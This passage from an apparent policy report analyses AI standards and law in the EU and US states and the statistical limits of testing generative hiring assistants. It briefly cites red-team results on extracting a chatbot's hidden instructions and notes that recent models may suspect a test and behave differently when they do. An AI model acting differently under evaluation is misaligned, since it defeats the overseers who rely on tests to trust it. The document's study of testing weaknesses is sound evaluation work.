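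A positive result would let JTC 21 skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC said in 2025 that the committee would then address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Any flaws that commenters found in the May draft, including the outdated reference to Part 1, could therefore remain in the first edition.

A negative enquiry result would delay the standard further but allow the text to be revised. EN 18286 failed its first enquiry in January 2026 because too few national members voted in favour and those members represented too small a share of the population. It attracted 1,288 comments, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it less than six months later. The iTeh catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for the risk standard. The Commission would then have about eight months to assess and cite it before the duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027.

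## How American law uses voluntary frameworks

In the United States, each state legislature decides whether following a voluntary document such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 has any legal effect. Where no statute covers the point, courts decide how much weight to give the document. The EU gives standards legal effect through a single procedure, citation in the Official Journal, and the United States has no equivalent for AI.

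Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares the laws of five states and how courts treat industry standards. A voluntary framework can have four legal uses.

| Legal use | Example | Key wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state has replaced | Deployers need a "risk management policy and program" aligned with a recognised framework | Having no such programme is a violation, even if nobody suffers harm |
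| Affirmative defence | Texas's AI law | A defendant "may not be found liable" if it meets certain conditions | A company can escape a penalty for a violation that did occur |
| Duty to disclose | California's law on the most advanced models | Developers publish how far they use "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Silence is a violation, but a decision not to follow a standard isn't |
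| Evidence of reasonable care | Court decisions on negligence | Industry standards are "often highly probative" | The judge or jury weighs the standard along with everything else |

An authority can overcome the EU's presumption of conformity by proving that the company broke the law. With an affirmative defence, the company has to prove certain facts, but if it does, it wins even though it broke the law.

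### Colorado's duty and defence

Colorado's 2024 act covered high-risk AI, including hiring tools. If the retail chain had used version A, the CV-scoring classifier, for a store in Denver, it would have needed a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The act also gave a company an affirmative defence against the state's attorney general if it found and cured the violation itself and otherwise complied with one of those frameworks.

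The duty would have made every deployer set up a process, and the defence would have given companies a reason to use it to look for problems. Neither provision would have set a maximum difference in rejection rates.

The act never took effect. Businesses criticised its broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Legislators had been trying to revise it since 2024 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The order did not decide whether the act was valid. The attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein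 Sandler).

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, the replacement for the Colorado AI Act, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* names no outside standard, and it neither requires companies to follow one nor offers a defence to those that do.

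Instead, the act gives rights to individuals. The chain must tell applicants that it uses version A. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the chain has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and must not simply default to its output. The software company must tell the chain about the tool's intended uses, known limitations and significant updates. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

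For Version B, the assistant that the chain built on a rented language model, the chain is a deployer but not a developer, because the act excludes tools that a company builds for internal use. The AI company owes the chain documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed its model for this kind of decision. If it sells a general-purpose assistant, the chain may have to explain the system to applicants even though the AI company owes it no information.

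The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects that the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The criticism is fair, because even if version A rejected qualified people with a career gap twice as often as others, the chain could send every notice on time and never have to measure the difference. But a rejected applicant can use a right to human review, whereas she would probably never have seen the chain's risk management programme.

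The new act also leaves discrimination law in place and expressly states that complying with the act is no defence to violating any other law. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract cannot make the chain pay for the software company's own discrimination. The software company therefore still has a financial reason to test for bias, even though the act does not require it.

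### What the Texas defence protects

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, so version A's treatment of career gaps would probably not break this law. The chain could break it, however, if a regional manager in Texas instructed version B to rank women below men and a court treated the manager's intent as the chain's.

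Section 552.105(e) sets out when a defendant cannot be liable. Fryc describes it as a defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, also treats substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI as sufficient on its own. The wording of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* does not support that reading. Apart from cases where someone else misuses the system, it protects a defendant that "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of the following:

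- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile or another recognised framework.

The last item in the statute begins with the condition about NIST and ends with "an internal review process", which describes how the defendant discovered the violation. Those words would be unnecessary if following NIST's profile were enough by itself, so following it protects a company only when the company's own internal review finds the violation.

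| How the chain learns of the manager's instruction | Does it follow a recognised framework? | Does the defence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An internal review of the assistant's settings | Yes | Yes |
| An internal review of the assistant's settings | No | No |
| An adversarial test | No | Yes |
| A complaint from a recruiter | No | Yes |
| It never discovers the violation | Yes | No |

The NIST framework matters only for internal reviews. A company that tests its systems and listens to complaints can have the defence without adopting any framework. The Texas law therefore gives companies less reason to follow NIST than the summaries suggest, and a stronger reason to look for violations.

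The defence does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it would let the chain discover the instruction in a test, leave it in place and still avoid liability. A court might well reject that reading, since the neighbouring provisions are all about curing violations. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation within that time, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent another. A company that follows NIST but missed the violation can still avoid a suit this way.

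A company faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that it does not cure, and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. A continuing violation adds $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so 30 days could add $60,000 to $1.2 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, so a woman whom version B ranked last would have to sue under ordinary discrimination law, where this defence does not apply.

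A company that relies on the framework for its defence may have trouble proving that it "substantially complies", because the act does not define the phrase and NIST issues no certificates. The chain would need records of what it did under the profile. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might be easier to present, but only if its scope covered version B. The act refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so a company may have to change its procedures when NIST revises the profile.

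### What a duty to disclose can prove

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They might cover the AI company behind version B but not the retail chain. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. In all three states, large developers must implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to DLA Piper (2026).

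California requires developers to disclose whether and to what extent they incorporate national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. New York requires them to explain how they "handle" incorporating such standards. According to Fryc, neither state requires developers to adopt any particular standard.

A disclosure proves what a developer said on a certain date. If a company writes that it "takes account of relevant international standards where appropriate", an outsider learns almost nothing and could hardly show that the statement was false. If the company instead names a standard and says that it applies that standard's test procedure before every release, an investigator can ask for the test records. A missing test would suggest that the company had broken the legal requirement to comply with its own framework.

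Precise statements are much better evidence but riskier for a company to make. A developer that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to promise little and word it vaguely. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, because customers and researchers can compare them and ask why one is less specific than another.

Illinois also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins). An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, but if the company promised very little, a clean audit shows only that it kept those few commitments. And since these frameworks concern catastrophic risks, even an excellent one would not show the retail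 chain how the model treats applicants with a career gap.

Montana's SB 212 requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers external standards. This is a weaker duty than Colorado's former requirement to align with an external standard. For example, a water company could read NIST's framework, leave out the parts that did not suit a pumping station, and record why. That record would be evidence that the company had considered the standard, but it would not establish that the pumps were safe.

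### Standards as evidence in court

Courts were using voluntary standards as evidence long before any state passed an AI law. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Industry standards help the court decide what reasonable care required.

In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a girl had been injured on climbing equipment at her school. The trial judge did not let the jury hear about national playground safety guidelines. South Carolina's Court of Appeals held that this was a mistake, even though the guidelines did not bind the school. A claimant can therefore use a voluntary standard against an organisation that never adopted it. In a 2012 case against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida also treated advisory guidelines as admissible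 but "not conclusive".

These cases matter most for AI that can injure people. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand, the manufacturer could present its ISO/IEC 42001 records as evidence of care, while the worker's lawyer could point to monitoring that the standard describes and the manufacturer skipped. A rejected job applicant would normally sue for discrimination instead, and the employer would have to justify the disparity, not just show that it was careful.

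Product liability is different because, under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Most states still let the jury hear whether the product met industry standards, since this may help show whether the design was adequate, but a minority do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a case about a carpenter's fall from a mobile scaffold, a Pennsylvania appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude evidence that the scaffold met industry standards. Courts that exclude such evidence reason that a whole industry can make the same defective product.

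Fryc argues that following NIST or ISO standards could be decisive in most strict-liability cases about AI. That seems too optimistic, because a jury that hears about a standard can still find the product defective, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the manufacturer's management system, not the robot. Courts also haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product, although people suing chatbot companies have argued that it should.

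Compliance can also affect punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Courts often accept that a company acted in good faith if it followed industry standards, but not always. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), another vehicle hit a minivan from behind, and a front seat collapsed backwards and killed a baby. The seat complied with the federal safety standard, and other manufacturers built similar seats. Tennessee's Supreme Court still upheld about $13.4 million in punitive damages, because there was evidence that the company knew its seats could injure children but had not fixed the problem or warned customers.

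The case shows why a good risk file can hurt the company that wrote it. After an accident, the records that a management standard requires can prove that the company knew about the risk. If the robot's manufacturer had recorded that its sensors sometimes missed a gloved hand, and had accepted the risk to save money, its ISO/IEC 42001 file would help the injured worker. Keeping records is still wise, since a manufacturer without them could hardly show that it took care. But a company that finds a serious risk needs to act on it, even if the risk is below the limit it set for itself.

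Fryc writes that courts are already using frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but the article cites no decision in which a court did so. Its authorities on industry standards concern older products and activities, such as playgrounds, scaffolds and cars, and the one AI case it cites illustrates the argument that a chatbot is a defective product. Such a ruling may exist, but the evidence so far supports only a prediction that courts will treat AI frameworks as they have treated other voluntary standards. That prediction is reasonable because nothing in the older cases depended on the type of technology.

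### Proposals in the states

Before Colorado replaced its act, Fryc surveyed bills in other states that would give voluntary frameworks more legal force. Washington's HB 2157 comes closest to the European model, because it would presume that a company following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 conforms to the law. New York's S 1169 would require companies to follow NIST's framework or another standard that the attorney general designates. The bill would therefore settle who decides whether a framework counts as recognised, which Texas leaves open.

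Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product-liability lawsuits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet on the training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results. A deployer would only need a risk management framework that incorporates external standards.

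Such a law would go much further than the court decisions. An injured person can currently argue that a product was dangerous even though it met the standard, as the baby's family did in *Flax*. Under these bills, that argument could fail because the manufacturer had done the required tests and paperwork. The protection might encourage more companies to test their systems, but it would be hard to justify while the available frameworks let companies set their own limits on risk.

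Opposition can also come from the federal government. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on advanced AI died in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the Trump administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that pre-empts state AI laws in general, but the administration has tried to restrain the states by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps.

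In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

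EPIC replies that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to pre-empt state law. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, and the Commission's statement is only a proposal. A court could still accept the legal theory behind the statement. In the meantime, the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may influence state legislatures even if the administration's legal position is weak.

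The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. Obernolte's office says it would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Trahan's office published in July 2026 describes duties stronger than California's. Large developers would have to incorporate widely accepted standards and best practices into their published frameworks, not just disclose whether they do. The frameworks would also have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official.

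The bill also proposes a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which most of the voluntary frameworks lack. Independent organisations would assess whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The summary does not explain how to compare those benefits with a risk such as a small chance of 50 deaths, so assessors could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

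As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The bill would leave in place generally applicable laws and state rules for deployers and users. An injured worker could still cite NIST's framework in a negligence case, and Colorado could still require the retail chain to explain its rejections.

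Trahan has since changed her position on pre-emption. On 19 November, she released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The new version would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, and keep those that protect them more. The federal duty to incorporate standards might then replace California's duty to disclose their use, while a stricter state audit requirement could survive. It is still unclear who would decide which of two different rules is more protective. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, when bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

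## Where standards and tests fail for generative systems

American and European laws will keep referring companies to standards and tests however the pre-emption dispute ends, and many of these come from product safety. To certify a kettle, a laboratory tests a few samples from the production line. The result holds for the other kettles because they share a design and everyone knows what a kettle is for. This reasoning works fairly well for version A, the CV-scoring classifier, but much less well for version B, the assistant that the retail chain built on a rented language model.

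### Six assumptions behind a product test

| Assumption | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | It scores CVs for shop jobs | Recruiters can ask it to rank, compare or write to applicants |
| Known training data | The chain's past hiring decisions | Mostly text that the AI company chose and the chain can't inspect |
| A fixed product | It changes only when the software company retrains it | The AI company can update the model overnight |
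| Repeatable outputs | The same CV always scores 64 | The same CV may make the shortlist on Monday and miss it on Tuesday |
| A measurable error rate | The chain can count qualified applicants who score below 70 | A written assessment has no single right answer |
| A person able to intervene | Recruiters can read the CVs below the cut-off before rejecting anyone | It can send 300 rejection emails before anyone reads one |

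The chain can measure how badly some of these assumptions fail. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a repeatability test in which a model scores the same CVs seven times. The five CVs with the highest average scores form a reference shortlist, and the testers count how many of them drop out of the top five in each run. Seven runs give 35 places, so if the reference CVs lose 5 of them, the disagreement is 14%.

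Changing the model can also change what a score means. *Can AI Judge You?* compared the scores four language models gave CVs with the same models' yes-or-no decisions about whom to shortlist. The cut-off that best matched those decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. If the AI company replaced one model with another, a score of 60 could go from a yes to a no without any change to the CV or the chain's own software.

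### Seven gaps in the AI Act

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) look for similar failures in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which set the requirements for high-risk systems. They identify seven gaps and propose 43 automated checks, each of which produces a pass or fail and a record linked to the relevant article. They tried the checks on a chatbot that gives regulated advice and handles 12,000 queries a day, and on a system that writes marketing text.

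Article 10 requires providers to manage their data properly, which is difficult when outputs are not repeatable. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and if it searches a database before answering, it may retrieve different documents each time. The proposed check requires logs that let someone reconstruct the model's input. The chatbot's operators had not logged its randomness setting for each request, so if two customers asked the same question and got contradictory advice, they might never find out why. Complete logs would help the chain investigate a complaint about version B, but they couldn't prove that an answer was right or that the assistant would give it again.

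The gap on training data is narrower than it looks. The AI Act requires only a summary of training content from the developer of a general-purpose model, and Paul and Nandy argue that a company building on the model has to document only the data it adds. Their check confirms that the developer's summary exists in a machine-readable form and looks for the source of each added example. The chatbot's underlying model passed, but a third of the 42,000 expert examples its operators added had no recorded source. The check doesn't establish whether the developer's summary is complete or true.

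Another gap is that a system can change after release without being reassessed. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and refreshing a database or rewording an instruction may not count as one. Three rebuilds of the chatbot's document database in six weeks raised its rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, although the model stayed the same. The check compares a digital fingerprint of the database with the one from the last assessment and requires new tests if they differ. It would detect a change to version B's database but not a model update on the AI company's servers, because the chain has no copy of the model to fingerprint.

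Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks, but training can give a model abilities that nobody foresaw. The chatbot's risk register listed 14 risks, but none covered the multi-step reasoning about regulations that the chatbot had gained from additional training. Paul and Nandy propose monthly tests for new abilities and a full reassessment if one appears. The chain might test whether version B has begun to infer applicants' ages from their CVs. But a clean result covers only the abilities that someone thought to test for.

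Human oversight, which Article 14 requires, fails when a system acts faster than anyone can read. Under the proposed check, the system must wait for approval before an irreversible action, such as sending a rejection email. It can take a reversible action, such as moving a CV to another folder, if someone reviews it later. For everything else, people review a sample. The team read 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and the check flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality. The right number depends on what the team wants to know. If 5% of answers are bad, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points can take about 385. Reviewers may still fail to recognise a bad answer in a sample of either size.

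Article 15 asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness, and Paul and Nandy turn the phrase into a number that the provider has to declare:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the pass rate that the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop the provider will accept, and the floor comes from a published test or, once one is available, a harmonised standard. Suppose the chain claims that version B resists 96% of attacks, tolerates a drop of 3 points and uses a floor of 85%. The assistant then has to resist 93%. If the chain had claimed only 88%, the assistant would have to resist only 85%. An assessor can see the choice in the formula, but a provider can still make the test easier to pass by claiming less.

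The results depend heavily on which attacks the testers include. A set of 200 attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions 23% of the time and prohibited advice 8% of the time. The marketing system's filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of technically true but misleading claims.

The last gap is fairness in open-ended text, which has no selection rate to compare between groups. Paul and Nandy's check changes a detail that suggests the user's age, income, origin or sex, then measures eight features of the answer, such as its tone and how strongly it recommends something. The chatbot's answers differed significantly on three of these features. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the eight features will miss other kinds of bias. A biased system can also pass if the provider tests too few answers, because a system fails only when a difference is statistically significant.

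The checks found all eight problems that a team of lawyers and engineers had found by hand in the chatbot, and all four in the marketing system. For the chatbot, this took 18 hours of work instead of 72. But the comparison covers only two systems and can't reveal problems that both methods missed. Paul and Nandy also judged failures against their own reading of the AI Act, which courts and regulators may not share.

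### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the chain runs version B on 1,000 applications, looks for summaries that invent a dismissal, and finds none. As with the auditors' sample of shortlists, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the assistant's true failure rate. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. The true number of failures could be zero, but the result is also consistent with up to 3,000 in a million uses, or 60 among the chain's 20,000 applications a year.

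*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Chance that 2,100 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
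| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | About 30,000 |

Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If a failure does not appear in a few hundred prompts, that is good evidence that it happens less often than once in a hundred uses, but almost no evidence about whether it happens once in ten thousand.

Finding out whether a new version is better takes even more data. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures before or after extra training, so testers can't tell whether the training made failures rarer.

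The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the chain reaches 1,000 trials by taking 100 CVs and wording the request in ten ways, the ten results for each CV tend to agree. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 0.6%.

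Repeating a request is still worthwhile, because a system that answers well once may occasionally answer badly. If version B invents a dismissal for a particular CV 2% of the time, a single run will probably miss it, while 150 runs have a 95% chance of catching it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores on a brief safety test could fail at quite different rates when given the same prompts many times. But 150 runs on one CV don't show how the system will treat the next applicant, so the chain needs to test many CVs several times each.

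### When the users or the model change

More trials don't help if the testers' requests differ from the users'. Suppose the testers write complete, polite requests, but 5% of real requests are hurried fragments such as "anyone decent for Sat?". Suppose also that version B fails on a fifth of those fragments. Even if it never fails on the rest, it fails in 1% of uses, or 10,000 in a million, which is more than three times the supposed upper bound.

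Kaur compared two popular safety test sets with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to what deliberate attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

An update also invalidates the bound, because the 1,000 clean trials were run on a model that the chain no longer uses. Average scores can hide how much has changed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching on a reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models lowered their average accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 3 points. But across different wordings of each question, the models became more likely to answer correctly on 25% of the questions and less likely on 32%. After an update, the chain therefore needs to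 retest even the kinds of CV that caused no trouble before.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave the models questions from 20 public tests and let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval word for word, along with the reference solutions.

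ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models, 85.2, but its average fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions. That adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway. Two of the other models lost less than 2 points, so developers can evidently avoid severe leakage.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce details of some problems or solutions from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Engineers also examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4%, such as tests that rejected correct answers. The 138 problems were not a random sample, but the flawed ones alone make up 16% of the 500 in the test.

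*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when regulators rely on such scores, their judgments have the same faults. The chain can get a more reliable result by testing version B on its own past applications, because these were never public. It should check that its contract bars the AI company from training on them, or the next model may already have learned the answers.

The wording of questions affects test results more than most test reports indicate. Faghih and colleagues rephrased questions without changing their meaning and put them to more than 20 models. The median model answered correctly under some wordings but not others for 37% of questions in a general-knowledge test and 55% in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Random variation explains only part of this. When one model answered the same TruthfulQA wording twice, one answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of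 cases, compared with 17.2% for two different wordings. Many of the models tested were small or old, so newer, larger models may well be steadier.

For hiring, the average success rate is also the wrong summary. If version B handles a request correctly in 90% of wordings, five recruiters who phrase it independently have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of all getting a correct answer, while at least one almost certainly will. Faghih and colleagues found that about half of the model pairs with nearly equal averages swapped places when ranked by one of these measures instead of the other. The chain needs the stricter measure, which requires every wording to succeed, because an applicant usually gets only one reading. An outside assessor should also reword the chain's prompts, since rerunning them unchanged tests only whether the result is repeatable, a distinction that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws.

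Testers rarely have time to read thousands of answers, so they often use another language model as a grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one grader 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but defined harm the same way. The measured share of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers never changed. A provider could choose the wording that produced the lowest rate and truthfully report 13.3%. The measured rate varied by almost 40 percentage points for copyright but did not change for harassment.

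Hiring is probably one of the subjects that are harder to grade consistently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six graders and found them fairly consistent on overt harms such as violence, but much less so on automated decisions and on advice in regulated fields. In those areas, one grader called most of the answers unsafe, unlike the others. A high percentage of agreement can hide this inconsistency. If two graders each label 98% of answers safe at random, they will agree about 96% of the time. A compliance report should therefore state how far the graders agree beyond chance.

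Consistent grades still don't establish what a result means. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes software that accurately predicts how long employees will stay, and an employer who takes a prediction of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence. People also leave because of working conditions or better offers, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that the software has measured diligence. If version B rates an applicant as unreliable because she has had several short jobs, that inference is unsupported for the same reason. Many tests of language models are also vague about what they measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 such tests, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they were measuring or none at all.

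Recent models also often suspect that they are in a test, and they may behave differently when they do.

### When the assistant acts on its own

Suppose the chain lets version B work overnight, shortlisting applicants, sending rejections and booking interviews through another company's scheduling agent. If the job takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time, which a test of single answers would not show.

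Tests of whole tasks can also be flawed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular tests for agents. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Testers often use a language model to play the user, and changing that model shifted agents' success rates by up to 9 points. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a system could score well on average but work poorly for some of the chain's recruiters.

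Standards for human oversight offer little help with chains of agents. ISO/IEC 42105 gives only guidance and does not cover such chains as a whole, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. When NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, it recognised that people can't meaningfully oversee long-running agents in real time.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for building oversight into a system's design and says this is compatible with Article 14. For example, the chain could block version B from sending a rejection until a recruiter has opened the CV. This control works however fast the system runs, but only for harms the designers anticipated.

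### Who holds the evidence

The chain and the AI company each hold part of the evidence about version B.

| Evidence | AI company | Retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | Its own records | A published summary |
| What an update changed | Its own records | Whatever the AI company announces |
| General safety tests | Prompts, grading instructions and all results | Published results |
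| Recruiters' requests and the assistant's answers | Perhaps temporary logs | Full logs, if it keeps them |
| Who got an interview and how they did in the job | Nothing | Its own records |

If an assistant that a chain uses to screen job applicants starts to overlook people with a career gap after a model update, neither the chain nor the AI company can easily find the cause alone. The AI company knows what changed in the model, and the chain knows whom it rejected.

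The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* objects that this documentation is only high-level and omits details those companies need for a conformity assessment. Under Article 25(4), the two sides are supposed to fill the gap with a written agreement. A large bank might negotiate access to test records, but a retailer that accepts standard terms online probably won't get it.

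It is also unclear how much the chain has to document. In Paul and Nandy's reading, the chain is responsible only for the data it adds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act's rules on training data can also cover personal data used to train the underlying model, in which case the chain would need the developer to disclose where those data came from. The chain can fulfil the duty that Paul and Nandy's reading gives it, but then nobody outside the AI company examines most of what shaped the assistant.

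*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* points out that customers lack minimum standards and open test data for judging finished tools, so buying one would not solve the problem. Whichever it chooses, the chain should ask for a fixed model version, advance notice of updates and enough detail to repeat the seller's tests.

### Medicine and aviation also certify under uncertainty

Defenders of testing can reply that no field requires certainty. Regulators, for example, approve drugs after trials too small to reveal rare side effects. Drug-safety specialists use the same 3/n rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that a drug never causes it.

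Medicine deals with this partly by continuing to measure after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a follow-up study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population, so they added a comparison group to help judge whether the drug was responsible.

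The comparison with drug approval supports testing an AI system before use and monitoring it afterwards, but it gives less reason to trust the results. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas an AI company may change its model several times a year. Patients can also report bad reactions, but an applicant who never learns why an AI assistant passed her over has no specific fault to report.

The chain could, however, copy the comparison group by having recruiters judge 1,250 randomly chosen CVs each year without seeing the assistant's assessment. It could compare their decisions with those made by recruiters who saw the assessment. At three minutes a CV, the judging would take about 63 hours a year.

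Aviation sets a far stricter target of no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for a system on a large passenger aircraft. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead study how each part fails, add backups and calculate the chance that everything fails together. For software, certifiers rely heavily on a strict development process.

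Aviation therefore supports the case for process standards, but those standards are only part of its safety system. Manufacturers need approval for design changes, airlines must report serious incidents, and independent investigators publish what went wrong. The AI Act also requires incident reports and monitoring after sale, but it lets providers of hiring tools assess themselves.

Backups are also harder to build from language models. Suppose version B wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants, and a second model that reviews the rejections misses 1% of those mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the pair would wrongly reject 1 in 10,000 qualified applicants. If both models mark people down for career gaps because they were trained on similar text, the pair could still wrongly reject nearly 1 in 100. A recruiter who reads the CV before seeing either model's output is probably a better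 backup.

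## Instruments written for general-purpose models

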